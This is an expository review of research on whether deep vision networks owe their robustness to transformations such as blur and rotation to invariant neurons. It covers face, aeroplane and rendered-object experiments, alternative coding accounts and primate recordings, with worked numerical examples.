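Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People were less accurate when the metamers were matched at later layers, and were near chance for the latest layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. The networks were therefore nearly invariant to some enormous changes, including ones that make the object unrecognisable to people. But to find out whether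 the same networks are invariant to blur or rotation, researchers still have to transform the image and compare the network's activity before and after.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that looks for the limits of a single neuron's invariance. It starts with an image that activates the neuron very strongly. It then searches for images that differ as much as possible from the first, either in their pixels or in the activity they produce in an earlier layer of the network (the stretch), while changing the neuron's activity as little as possible (the squeeze).

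The team tested 77 of the units that score categories in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Stretching the pixels produced images further from the starting image than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other, but reduced the units' activity by only 34 per cent on average. The most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of scale altered the pixels less but reduced activity more. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, whereas stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

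These units tolerated some changes far better than the changes researchers usually test, so a low score for rotation doesn't mean that a neuron has no invariance. A fall of 34 per cent is still a substantial change, and would score about 0.80 on Jang and colleagues' formula. The main experiments tested units that score categories, so they measure the stability of an output, but the team also got the method to work for neurons in intermediate layers.

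### Axes, weights and chance

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the 2009 measure, which scores neurons one by one, assumes that individual neurons specialise in particular invariances. The paper instead measures how sensitive a network's activations are to a transformation relative to other changes.

Whether a network contains a perfectly invariant neuron can depend on how we divide the same activity among its neurons. In the toy network with two neurons per category, the pair's activities change from (1, 1) to (1.9, 0.1), and the neurons score 0.69 and 0.18. If we replace them with one neuron that outputs their sum and another that outputs their difference, the sum stays at 2 and scores 1, while the difference goes from 0 to 1.8 and scores 0. With suitable readout weights, the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

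This freedom is greatest at the penultimate layer, because the readout only takes weighted sums and can undo any reversible mixing. In earlier layers, the network sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately, so the division into neurons is less arbitrary. Reversible mixing preserves exact invariance, so it affects only scores for partial invariance.

A neuron's coefficient also doesn't measure how strongly the readout depends on that neuron. Suppose ten neurons are active for an image, and nine have a coefficient of 1 while the tenth has 0.2. The average is 0.92, but if the readout gives almost all its weight to the tenth neuron, the transformation could still change the answer. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge a neuron's importance without the weights on its output. One remedy would be to weight each neuron's coefficient by its contribution to the category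 score, which is its activity multiplied by its readout weight. Doubling the activity and halving the weight leaves this product unchanged.

It also helps to know what score a neuron would get by chance. If f(x) and f(T(x)) were unrelated and each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score would be 2(1 − ln 2), or about 0.61. For a neuron that is silent for most images, the chance score would be close to 0, because an unrelated image would rarely activate it. Unlike the whole-layer scores, the invariance coefficient doesn't include a comparison with other images. Jang and colleagues instead compare their networks with ones trained only on untransformed images, which shows how much invariance training on transformed images added.

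### Testing whether invariance causes robustness

Even a perfect measure of invariance couldn't show whether it causes a network's robustness or is only a by-product. To find out, researchers would have to change the network's internal activity and see what happens to its outputs.

One way is to run the network on T(x), but replace part of its activity at some layer with the activity for x:

h_new = h(T(x)) + P(h(x) − h(T(x))).

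P selects the neurons or directions to replace, and the rest of the network processes h_new as usual. Replacing all of the activity would be pointless, because the network would produce the same output as for x.

Suppose a network's margin, the dog score minus the wolf score, is 2n₁ + n₂ − 2, where n₁ and n₂ are the activities of two neurons. For a sharp image of a dog, n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 1, so the margin is 3. Blurring the image changes the activities to 0.4 and 0.9, which lowers the margin to −0.3, and the network misclassifies the dog as a wolf. Restoring n₂ alone raises the margin only to −0.2, but restoring n₁ alone raises it to 2.9, so the change in n₁ caused the mistake.

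This explains a failure of robustness, but it can't show that invariant neurons cause success, because their activity is already the same for both images and replacing it has no effect. To test that, researchers could take blurred photographs that the network classifies correctly and alter the invariant neurons' activity by as much as blurring alters the activity of the other neurons. If the network relies on the invariance, accuracy should fall further than it does after equally large changes elsewhere in the layer. The most useful images would come from unseen-transformed categories, where invariance is supposed to explain the most.

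A test that swaps some neurons' activity between two images needs controls, because the resulting mixture may be unlike anything a real image produces, and the network could fail for that reason alone. Swapping the same neurons' activity between two sharp photographs of the same dog would show how much the swap itself harms performance. It would also be better to intervene before the penultimate layer, because at that layer anyone who knows the readout weights can calculate the result without running the experiment.

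Jang and colleagues' ablations don't go this far, since they switch neurons off entirely. Lenc and Vedaldi came closer with a network that can't handle upside-down photographs. They undid the change that flipping causes in the network's activity, passed the corrected activity to the later layers, and restored most of the accuracy. The matching experiment on a robust network would disturb its invariant neurons and measure how much accuracy it loses.

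## What did the neural activity show?

The across-category test did not show whether networks recognised blurred photographs of new people because their neurons had become invariant. Zaidi and colleagues measured the neurons' activity and found that invariance rose with across-category accuracy. But networks with very little invariance still recognised transformed images from categories whose images had been transformed during training. Experiments on other kinds of objects showed a similar pattern, and one team deliberately raised invariance to test whether accuracy would also rise.

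### Invariance rose with the number of transformed categories

The team calculated the invariance coefficient, the 0-to-1 score of how little an active neuron's response changes, for neurons in the penultimate layer. They first compared networks trained with every category transformed with networks trained only on untransformed images. For every transformation, the networks trained on transformed images had more invariant neurons. So training on blurred faces changes how the neurons respond to blur, in addition to fitting the readout to the activity that blurred faces produce.

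This invariance built up from layer to layer, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found in networks trained without labels.

The coefficients also rose with the number of seen-transformed categories. Zaidi and colleagues calculated them separately for seen-transformed and unseen-transformed categories, and the two sets were nearly identical except when very few categories were transformed in training. Once many people had appeared blurred in training, blur changed a typical neuron's activity about as little for people shown only in sharp photographs as for those shown blurred.

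The rise in invariance was much larger for local transformations such as blur and high-pass filtering, which leave the parts of a face in place, than for geometric ones such as rotation and thinning. The accuracy results followed the same order. An Inception network trained on the faces also showed a gradual rise in invariance.

The team takes the matching coefficients to mean that invariance does not depend on the category. That is probably right, but the match is in the spread of scores across the whole layer, so different neurons could be invariant in each group. Suppose one neuron scores 0.9 for seen-transformed people and 0.3 for the others, and a second neuron scores the reverse. Both groups then average 0.6, although neither neuron is invariant for everyone. Comparing each neuron's two scores would show whether the same neurons are invariant for both groups.

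### When only a few categories appear transformed

The exception for small numbers is important. Jang and colleagues conclude that invariance can't explain why a network trained with ten blurred people recognises those ten, since the network fails on blurred images of everyone else. That conclusion would be wrong if the network had neurons that were invariant to blur for those ten only, but then the coefficients for the ten would be high.

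The coefficients for this case are published only in plots, but Zaidi and colleagues say they show "almost no invariance". This is much better evidence against category-specific invariance than the failure on other people, because it comes from the neurons' responses.

The team attributes the difference between the two groups to a lack of invariance, but if neither group had any invariance, their scores should be similar. One group may have had slightly more than the other, or the difference may be noise, since the coefficient for ten people is based on far fewer images than the coefficient for the other 378.

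A small set of invariant neurons would also be easy to miss, even if the readout relied almost entirely on them. Suppose 400 neurons are active for an image, and 40 have a coefficient of 1 while the other 360 have a coefficient of 0.1. The average would be only 0.19, and the 40 neurons would form a thin tail in a plot of the whole layer.

Zhou and colleagues found that their networks' outputs were less stable under rotation for rare Japanese characters than for common ones, which gives some reason to take category-specific invariance seriously. They ranked the characters from most to least common in 30 random orders, so the trend can't come from a few characters that happen to be hard to recognise when turned. The trend also appeared in other convolutional architectures. But these measurements are of outputs, so the difference may arise in the readout.

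### From "drives" to "contributes"

Zaidi and colleagues then plotted each network's invariance against its accuracy. Across-category accuracy correlated with invariance for all the transformations. Within-category accuracy didn't depend on invariance in the same way. The networks with the fewest transformed categories had the least invariance, but their within-category accuracy was close to 100 per cent.

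Those scores were high partly because the transformation gave a clue to the category. But this helps explain how a network can be robust without invariance, since a network that uses blur as a clue needs some activity that changes when the image is blurred.

In 2020 the team called the results "strong evidence that invariance drives robustness" when many categories appear transformed. In 2023 they wrote in the results section that invariance "contributes" to robustness, and added in the abstract that invariance does not always drive robustness, but they still used "drives" in the discussion section. The evidence is a correlation, so "contributes" fits it better than "drives" but still slightly overstates it.

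The networks in each plot differ in the number of seen-transformed categories, which could raise both invariance and accuracy without either causing the other. With more such categories, a network trains on more transformed images and a wider variety of them, and the transformation becomes a less useful clue to the category. The extra blurred images might make the neurons more invariant, for example, while accuracy rises only because the network stops giving every blurred face one of ten names. A better test would be to train many networks with the same number of seen-transformed categories but different random starting weights, and check whether the more invariant ones are also more accurate.

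With the same number of seen-transformed categories, networks generally gained more invariance and more across-category accuracy for blur than for rotation, so the number of categories alone can't explain why the two rise together. But rotation may be harder to learn, which could lower both invariance and accuracy.

The correlation is evidence against the alternative that the networks handle new categories with pairs of neurons whose changes cancel out in the readout, as in the toy network with activities s(1 + t) and s(1 − t). Such a network would have high accuracy but low coefficients, and there would be no particular reason for the two to rise together. They did rise together in the face and ImageNet networks, which makes cancellation a less likely explanation, although some could occur alongside invariance.

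### Raising invariance on purpose

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, went beyond correlation by training networks to be more invariant. In one experiment, a robotic arm photographed five objects, including a cup, a metal basket and a stuffed dolphin, under five lighting conditions. The team trained ResNet-18 networks on some of the 25 combinations of object and lighting and tested them on the rest. For example, a network might have to recognise the cup under a light in which it had seen only the dolphin and the basket.

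The team added a training penalty that grew with the distance between the activity that two images of the same category produced late in the network. The network therefore had to keep this distance small as well as name the objects correctly. When the training set contained 15 of the 25 combinations, accuracy on the missing ones rose by about 20 per cent.

This is better evidence that invariance causes robustness, because the team changed the training to increase invariance and accuracy also increased. But the penalty pulls together all images of a category, whether they differ in lighting, position or camera angle. It may help for a more general reason, such as grouping each category more tightly and leaving more space between groups.

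Sakai and colleagues also tried two methods that don't target invariance. They trained the networks long after accuracy on familiar combinations had levelled off, and adjusted a setting of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity using running averages. Both methods could substantially raise accuracy on the missing combinations. All three methods tended to make individual neurons more selective for one category and more invariant to orientation or lighting. Accuracy improved in most but not all trials where these properties increased.

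Hernández-García and colleagues had used a similar penalty on CIFAR-10 photographs, where a large increase in invariance hardly changed accuracy. Their test images varied in the same ways as the training images, whereas Sakai and colleagues tested combinations the networks had never seen. The two results fit the pattern in the face experiments, where invariance accompanied success on categories the networks had not seen transformed in training, but networks could succeed without it on the others.

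### Which new orientations a network can handle

The aeroplane experiment by Cooper and colleagues gives more detail about rotation. The team showed four types of network 10 to 40 of the 50 objects from every direction. The networks were a ResNet, a DenseNet (another convolutional design), a vision transformer and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the brain and has some later layers that feed their activity back into themselves.

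The team divided the orientations into small blocks and measured accuracy in each, rather than averaging over all of them. The networks did best near the familiar views, as expected. They also did well on a band of orientations further away, most of which looked like familiar views rotated within the image plane. A network familiar with an aeroplane only from the front could also recognise it in some views from behind, where the outline is the same.

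Cooper and colleagues turned these observations into a formula. Any orientation can be reached from any other by a single turn through some angle φ about some axis e. The formula uses two measures of how close a new orientation is to a familiar one:

A = 1 − φ/180°

E = |c · e|

Here c is the direction the camera points, and both c and e have length 1. A is higher for smaller turns, and a turn of 45 degrees gives 0.75. E is 1 for any turn in the plane of the picture and 0 when the axis is at right angles to the camera's line of sight. For each new orientation, the formula takes the highest value of A and the highest value of E over all the familiar orientations. It then does the same for views with a matching silhouette, passes each of the four numbers through an S-shaped curve, and adds the results.

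With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between the formula and the networks' accuracy in each orientation was above 0.8 in every condition. The team chose the curves' 12 parameters to make this same correlation as high as possible. The formula therefore describes well where the networks succeed, but the correlation is weaker evidence that it would predict the behaviour of a new network.

As the number of fully seen objects grew, E became a better predictor and A a worse one. So networks trained with few fully seen objects mainly recognised the other objects in orientations close to familiar ones. With more fully seen objects, they learned to handle rotations in the picture plane. Accuracy was no better than chance in orientations where the formula predicted failure. Halving the training data or starting from a network already trained on ImageNet produced the same pattern.

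### Invariance in the aeroplane networks

Cooper and colleagues measured invariance with almost the same ratio as Jang and colleagues, but applied it differently. For each object, they compared a neuron's average activity over all the familiar orientations with its average over a set of new ones. They counted a neuron only if both averages exceeded a threshold, whereas Jang and colleagues counted it if at least one response did.

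This makes a large difference when neurons active for the familiar views have no activity for the new ones. Suppose three neurons have average activities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 for the familiar views, and 0.7, 0 and 0 for the new ones. The first scores 0.93 and the others score 0. The average is 0.31 under Jang and colleagues' rule, but 0.93 under the stricter rule, which counts only the first neuron. So we can't tell from the aeroplane scores whether a network uses separate groups of neurons for different orientations. Averaging over many orientations can also hide changes within each set.

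Even so, for the partly seen objects, networks with higher invariance scores were more accurate in new orientations, and invariance was much higher for the orientations that networks could handle than for the ones they couldn't. The vision transformer had higher invariance scores overall but followed the same trend.

For the fully seen objects, by contrast, accuracy was close to perfect in every orientation, whatever the invariance score. These scores were still high for turns in the picture plane and low for turns that reveal another side, as with the other objects. A network could therefore name an aeroplane from below and from the front without its neurons responding to the two views in the same way.

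The networks reached near-perfect accuracy even where invariance was low. This supports the within-category finding from the face experiments and avoids one of its weaknesses, which is that the transformation gave a clue to the category. When 40 of 50 aeroplanes appear from every direction, an unusual view rules out only the other ten, so the orientation gives little help.

### Neurons tuned to shared features

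Cooper and colleagues propose that partly seen objects acquire some invariance in orientations the network never saw them in because they share features with fully seen objects. Suppose a neuron learns to detect a certain kind of tail fin. Because many aeroplanes with that fin appear at every angle, the neuron learns to respond to it at every angle. It will then also respond to a partly seen aeroplane with a similar fin in a new orientation.

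The explanation would account for why increasing the number of fully seen objects helps, since together they cover more of the features that a new object might have. It also predicts that a network's invariance for fully seen objects should match its invariance for partly seen ones. Cooper and colleagues found this match, with most pairs of scores differing by at most about 0.1. In a random sample of neurons, the fully seen and partly seen aeroplanes that most strongly activated each neuron tended to share parts.

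But the team didn't disable the shared neurons to see whether accuracy on partly seen objects fell. The matching scores could also come from general properties of the network, such as early layers responding similarly to an edge and a slightly rotated edge.

The proposal doesn't fully explain why the benefit is limited to turns in the picture plane, since the fully seen aeroplanes also appeared from every side. The team suspects that turns in depth are harder because they hide some parts of an object behind others. A related reason is that the effect of a turn in depth depends on the object's three-dimensional shape, whereas a turn in the picture plane moves the pixels of every object in the same way. In the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, too, invariance to turns in depth is only approximate.

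### Networks that name both the object and the viewpoint

Four of Cooper's co-authors had earlier worked with others on networks trained to identify both an object and the direction from which it was seen. One set of images showed six toy vehicles from six directions, and another showed five car models in computer-generated street scenes. The researchers left some combinations of object and direction out of training. For example, they left out side views of one car but included other views of that car and side views of other cars.

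The researchers varied the number of combinations in the training set but kept the number of images fixed. This let them separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of images, which the face experiments could not do. Greater variety made the networks better at new combinations and slightly worse at familiar ones.

The researchers scored each neuron on two properties. The first was selectivity, meaning how much more the neuron responds to its preferred category than to the others. If its average activity is a for the preferred category and b for the rest, then

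selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b).

The second was invariance, which they defined as 1 minus the gap between the neuron's highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. They combined selectivity and invariance into one score, the square root of their product. Suppose a neuron's activity for its preferred car is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from three viewpoints and averages 0.2 for other cars. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8 and its combined score is 0.69. A neuron that outputs 0.8 for every image has an invariance of 1 but a selectivity of 0, so its combined score is 0.

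For neurons that preferred a viewpoint, the researchers swapped the roles of category and viewpoint. The combined scores and the accuracy on new combinations both rose as the training set became more varied. When a single network did both tasks, about half its neurons came to specialise in category and half in viewpoint. Two separate networks, one for each task, had higher combined scores and did much better on new combinations, although the single network was slightly better on familiar ones. Doubling the single network's neurons didn't close the gap.

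This is likely because a network that only has to identify the car can discard the viewpoint, while one that has to identify both must keep the viewpoint information too. As in the other experiments, though, a change in training raised both the scores and the accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from invariance.

### Invariance for new kinds of objects after training on 50

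The most positive results come from Biscione and Bowers (2021), *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. They trained seven convolutional networks on rendered objects from ten classes, such as buses, bottles and tables. Each experiment varied every object by random amounts of one transformation: rotation, shifting, resizing, or a change of brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested the networks on ten new classes, such as chairs, guitars and sofas.

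The networks had no readout for the new classes, and adding one would have required more training, which might have erased the invariance. Biscione and Bowers therefore compared activity in the last layer. They showed a network a target object and five candidates, one of which was the same object transformed differently, and counted the trial as correct if that candidate's activity was the most similar to the target's. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The networks scored about 90 per cent for every transformation except viewpoint, where they scored about 70 per cent.

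Training on 5 objects per class, or 50 in total, worked as well as training on hundreds per class. But the invariance was specific to the transformation. Training on shifted objects didn't help with rotation, and brightness and contrast were the only pair where training on one helped with the other.

The two researchers also adjusted their similarity scores for networks that respond alike to everything:

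adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U),

where I is the average similarity between an object and its transformed version, and U is the average similarity between different objects. If I is 0.9 and U is 0.5, the result is 0.8. If both are 0.95, the result is 0, because the network doesn't distinguish a transformed object from a different one. Networks trained on transformed objects had high adjusted scores for the new classes, while those trained without transformations lost similarity quickly as the transformation grew stronger.

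An eighth network learned only to judge whether two images showed the same object. After training on rotated objects, it correctly judged 96.6 per cent of pairs from new classes. On photographs of real objects from a different collection, it scored 92.9 per cent. Without training on transformed objects, its accuracy was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

### Why rotation transferred so well here and so poorly for faces

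The five-way choice is much easier than the face test, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the very poor transfer of rotation in the face experiments. In the five-way choice, a rotated chair only has to resemble itself more than it resembles four other objects, most of them from different classes. In the face experiments, the right person's score has to be higher than those of 387 other people, whose faces all look broadly alike.

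The measures differ too. Biscione and Bowers used cosine similarity, which ignores the strength of the activity. If rotation halves the activity of every neuron, the cosine similarity is still 1, while the invariance coefficient is 0.67. They think this explains why Hernández-García and König, who used Euclidean distance, found low invariance in networks trained on transformed photographs. When Biscione and Bowers switched to Euclidean distance, their own scores also fell, although training on transformed objects still made a clear difference.

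The choice of measure matters less if the task doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activity. Halving all the activity halves the differences between category scores, except for the part set by the readout's bias terms, so the network will usually give the same answer. Cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on overall strength, may then better reflect what affects the network's answer, even though it is a looser test of strict invariance.

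The training also differed. Biscione and Bowers rotated their objects by random angles, so the training images covered the full range from upright to upside down. The face networks were trained only on upright faces and faces rotated by a fixed 90 or 180 degrees, with no angles in between. Perin and Deny's work on digits suggests that intermediate angles help a good deal.

The misleading cue was also missing, because every class in the experiments with rendered objects appeared transformed. Speicher and colleagues also transformed every training object, and they too found that invariance carried over almost completely to new objects of the same general kind.

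Biscione and Bowers warn that a network may have learned an invariance that doesn't show in its classification accuracy. That can explain only part of the weak transfer for rotated faces, because the neurons' invariance coefficients also rose much less for geometric transformations than for local ones.

The share of categories that appear transformed may matter more than their number. Ten classes were enough when they were the only classes in training, but transforming only ten of 388 people left a network with almost no invariance. To test this, researchers could train a face network with all 388 people rotated by random angles, then measure its invariance on people who weren't in the training set.

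## How can a network be robust when its neurons are not invariant?

In the face experiments, networks recognised rotated pictures of people they had seen rotated in training, even though rotation greatly changed the activity of most active neurons. Separate neurons may handle rotated and upright pictures. Alternatively, rotation may change the activity for each person without affecting the answer. Or the activity may change in a regular way in one layer, and a later step may discard the change. All three explanations would let a network recognise people it has seen rotated, but they predict different results for people it has not.

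### Separate neurons for transformed images

Jang and colleagues suggested specialisation because it could explain why a network succeeds on some blurred images and fails on others. Suppose one group of neurons learns to recognise ten people in blurred photographs, while another group handles sharp photographs of everyone. The network will name the ten correctly when they are blurred, but it will fail on blurred photographs of anyone else, because the neurons that respond to blurred images have not learned to recognise those people.

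To look for such neurons, the team used the specialisation score, which runs from −1 for a neuron that responds only to untransformed images to +1 for one that responds only to transformed images. If specialisation fully explained the robustness, most scores would lie near the two ends. For rotation, where training produced little invariance, some neurons scored near the ends, but many others were spread between them. The team concludes that specialisation explains the robustness only "to a certain degree".

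Some of the neurons in between may be partly specialised. A score of −0.5, for example, means that a neuron responds three times as strongly to the upright picture as to the rotated one. Others may respond to different features in the two versions. Suppose a neuron detects a dark curve near the bottom of the picture, which might be the mouth in an upright face and the hairline in an upside-down one. The appearance of a person's mouth is largely unrelated to that of their hairline, so turning the picture will raise the neuron's activity for some people and lower it for others. Its average score will be close to 0, although it is neither specialised nor invariant. Many such neurons together could still identify people, because each person would produce a characteristic pattern of activity in each orientation and the readout could learn both patterns.

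The published scores come from face networks trained with either every person transformed or none. They don't cover the networks trained with only a few people transformed, which had almost no invariance and are the hardest to explain. Specialisation is more plausible in those networks because the transformation itself helps identify the person, and neurons that respond only to transformed images would carry that information.

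Ablation could test the idea more directly. Switching off the neurons that score near +1 should ruin accuracy on rotated pictures but leave accuracy on upright ones mostly intact, and switching off those near −1 should do the reverse. Jang and colleagues switched off all the active neurons or all the inactive ones, regardless of which version of the image those neurons responded to more strongly.

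### Activity that moves but stays on the right side

A network doesn't need specialised neurons if the activity for each category stays on its own side of a boundary. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe this idea geometrically. The network's activity for an image is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point traces out a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. A readout that compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activity with a threshold divides the space with a flat boundary. It can recognise the face in every view if the face's whole surface lies on one side of the boundary and the surfaces of all other objects lie on the other.

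A flat boundary usually can't separate different objects in raw pixel space. DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two faces, Joe and Sam, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The images of each face formed a surface in pixel space, and the two surfaces were tangled like sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat boundary could separate them. The pixels contained the information needed to tell the faces apart, but a simple readout couldn't use it.

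DiCarlo and Cox then simulated two populations of neurons that solve the problem in different ways. In one, every neuron was perfectly invariant, so each face's surface shrank to a single point. In the other, each neuron responded somewhat more strongly to one of the faces, but its response also varied with pose, position and size. The surfaces in this second population stayed spread out, yet a flat boundary separated them just as cleanly. The second population also kept information about pose, which the first discarded. DiCarlo and Cox conclude that invariant single neurons are not the goal of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

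The simulation shows only that such a code is possible. The two researchers assigned the neurons' responses by hand, and said nobody yet knew how to compute responses like these from real images.

### What a single neuron has to preserve

Recordings from monkeys give better evidence. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, recorded 68 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques while the monkeys viewed a star, a triangle and a cross, alone or together, at the centre of gaze or slightly above or below it. The neurons were far from invariant. The typical neuron's response to its preferred shape was 35.9 per cent lower at the worst of the three positions than at the best.

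The team then trained simple readouts to report from the neurons' activity whether a particular shape was present, wherever it was. For shapes shown alone, the readouts were right 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding other shapes to the scene hardly changed this. Accuracy seems to have been modest largely because the recorded neurons were few and noisy, since it rose to about 80 per cent when the team simulated a population ten times as large from copies of them. The readouts also didn't give noticeably more weight to the neurons that changed least with position, as they should have if detecting the shapes depended mainly on invariant neurons.

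Many of these neurons still had the same order of preference among the shapes, which can be enough for the network to be robust. Suppose, for example, that one neuron prefers dogs and another prefers cars, and both respond half as strongly when the object moves up.

| | Dog, centre | Dog, above | Car, centre | Car, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
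| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 6 | 3 | −6 | −3 |

Each neuron has an invariance coefficient of only 0.67, but the difference between their outputs is positive for every dog and negative for every car. Now suppose the neurons' preferences switch when the object moves up, so that neuron 1 outputs 2 for the dog and 5 for the car, while neuron 2 outputs 5 and 2. The difference then gives the wrong answer for both objects in the upper position. No other weights and threshold would classify all four cases correctly either.

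Li and colleagues tested the principle in simulated populations, where they could vary one property at a time. Making neurons more or less sensitive to position had little effect on how well a readout could recognise an object anywhere, unless the neurons became so sensitive that they left parts of the scene uncovered. Recognition depended much more on whether the neurons kept their order of preference. Neurons that responded equally at all positions couldn't support a readout that had to report which object was where.

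Li and colleagues trained their readouts on every object in every position, because they wanted to know how well the neurons could support recognition given full experience. Their results therefore show that within-category robustness doesn't require invariant neurons. They don't show whether a readout trained on a star in only one position would recognise it in another, which is what the across-category test measures.

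### Keeping the information that recognition doesn't need

Recordings from macaques show that a simple readout can recover an object's position, size and pose better from the inferotemporal cortex than from V4, an earlier visual area, even though the inferotemporal cortex also supports recognition better. If the brain worked by becoming invariant, this information should instead fade along the visual pathway. A deep network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern as the macaques, so learning to name objects doesn't have to remove information about how they are placed, even when the task doesn't reward keeping it.

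This doesn't mean that individual neurons become more sensitive to position or pose. The information may be present in early areas too, but in a form that a simple readout can't use. Lindsey and Issa measure how well a population keeps pose separate from identity and other properties with the formula

factorisation = 1 − (variance caused by pose in the directions used by other properties) / (all variance caused by pose).

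Suppose changing an object's pose produces a variance of 10 in a population's activity, and 2 of this lies in the directions that carry identity and other properties. The factorisation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If both variances doubled, to 20 and 4, the population would be less invariant to pose, but its factorisation would still be 0.8.

Lindsey and Issa also compared many networks with 12 datasets from monkeys and humans, covering brain activity and behaviour. Networks that factorised pose and camera viewpoint more strongly tended to match the data better, while greater invariance to those two properties didn't predict a better match. For background and lighting, both invariance and factorisation were associated with a better match. These are correlations across networks, but they suggest that a visual system may treat transformations differently, for example by discarding information about lighting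 while keeping information about pose.

A separable code could explain either success or failure with unseen-transformed categories. If rotation shifts the network's activity in the same direction for every person, and the readout is insensitive to that direction, the network will recognise rotated pictures of people it has seen only upright. If the direction differs from person to person, the readout must be trained on rotated pictures of each person. The network would then succeed on the seen-transformed people and fail on the rest, as the face networks mostly did for rotation.

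Specialisation and a separable code predict the same failure, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Many neurons have intermediate specialisation scores, which fits a separable code better but doesn't prove that the networks use one.

A simulation by Lindsey and Issa shows why the layout of activity matters especially when examples are scarce. They encoded ten yes-or-no properties in a noisy population and trained a readout to report two of them. When the readout had only a few training examples, its accuracy fell as they brought the directions for those two properties closer together, even though the properties remained separable in principle. A category with no transformed training examples is an extreme case of this scarcity.

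### A change that a later layer discards

Early layers can also change their activity in an orderly way when the image changes, and later layers can then remove the change. Suppose a convolutional layer applies the same edge detector at five neighbouring positions, and an edge in the image produces the activities 0, 1, 9, 1 and 0. If the image shifts one position to the right, the activities become 0, 0, 1, 9 and 1. The layer is equivariant because the pattern moves with the image, but it isn't invariant. The four neurons that respond to at least one version of the image have invariance coefficients of 0 or 0.2.

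If a neuron in the next layer outputs the largest of the five values, its activity is 9 both times. Combining values in this way is called pooling. The neuron is invariant to this shift even though none of its input neurons are. But if the image shifts by three positions, the peak leaves the group and the output drops to 1. Hubel and Wiesel's proposal about cells in visual cortex relied on this kind of pooling.

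Whether a network counts as invariant therefore depends on the layer. For example, Lenc and Vedaldi counted many flip-invariant detectors late in AlexNet, but only after moving the activity back into place, so any strict invariance to the flip would have to arise in a later layer.

Specialised neurons can also feed into an invariant one. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.8 for a sharp nose and 0 for a blurred one, and another does the reverse. A neuron in the next layer that outputs the larger of their two values will output 0.8 for both noses. Finding specialised neurons in one layer therefore doesn't rule out invariant neurons in another.

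If no hidden layer combines the two nose detectors, the readout has to combine them, as in the four-neuron toy network. This matters little for categories seen transformed in training, but a lot for the others. Suppose dogs appear both sharp and blurred in training, while wolves appear only sharp. If a hidden layer pools the detectors, the readout learns a single weight from noses to "wolf", which also works for blurred noses. Without that pooling, the readout needs a separate weight from blurred noses to "wolf". The training set contains no blurred wolves, and every blurred nose in it belongs to some other animal, which tends to push that weight down. The network will then classify a blurred wolf as a dog.

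This would explain why the face networks tended to classify blurred strangers as people they had seen blurred. It also fits the finding that invariance and across-category robustness both rose much more for blur than for rotation, if more of the combining happened in the readout for rotation. But the same correlations also support the invariance hypothesis, and nobody in these experiments traced which neurons fed into which.

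Equivariance could also help with categories that a network has never seen transformed. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) points out that if a single formula describes the effect of rotation in the picture plane, it can predict the appearance of new objects at any angle. A convolutional layer has such a formula for shifts, because it uses the same weights at every position, but it has none built in for rotation. A network would have to learn rotated copies of each detector and which copies belong together, and it has little data to learn this from if it has seen only a few categories rotated.

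### Whether similarities between objects survive

All of these accounts concern how a network keeps one category apart from the others. In *Convolutional neural networks do not develop brain-like transformation tolerant visual representations*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2020) tested a further requirement by measuring whether the similarities among objects stay the same when all the objects change position or size.

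Suppose activity differs by 2 between a dog and a wolf, 8 between a dog and a car, and 7 between a wolf and a car. If the objects move and the differences become 1, 4 and 3.5, the structure is perfectly consistent, because every difference has halved and the dog is still much more like the wolf than like the car. If they become 6, 3 and 5, the structure has changed, because the dog is now closest to the car.

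Using brain scans, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that this consistency increased along the human visual pathway and was high in the higher visual areas. They found no such increase in 14 convolutional networks trained to categorise objects. If anything, consistency decreased from lower to higher layers, although these networks can classify objects despite such changes.

An exactly invariant layer would be perfectly consistent, because transforming the images would not change any of the differences between objects. A drop in consistency is therefore evidence against exact invariance in the higher layers. It is much weaker evidence against partial invariance, since small changes in activity can reorder objects that were almost equally similar.

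High consistency is weak evidence of invariance. If moving the objects halves all the activity, the differences between objects keep their proportions, and if it adds the same amount to a neuron's activity for every object, the differences don't change. Even raw pixels can be perfectly consistent, because when two objects on a plain background move by the same amount, their pixel-by-pixel difference moves with them and keeps its size. Convolutional layers largely share this property because they treat every position alike. If the similarities are computed separately for each position, a network's early layers should therefore score highly without doing anything to tolerate the change. This may partly explain why consistency falls with depth in networks but rises in the brain, where early visual areas devote far more neurons to the centre of gaze than to its surroundings.

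The measure is also stricter than classification requires. A network can label every object correctly while changing which objects it represents as similar, as long as no object crosses a category boundary. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, the same researchers suggest that networks probably do this by "brute force", grouping all the images that share a label without preserving the relations among objects. They expect this to require many training examples and generalize poorly to new objects.

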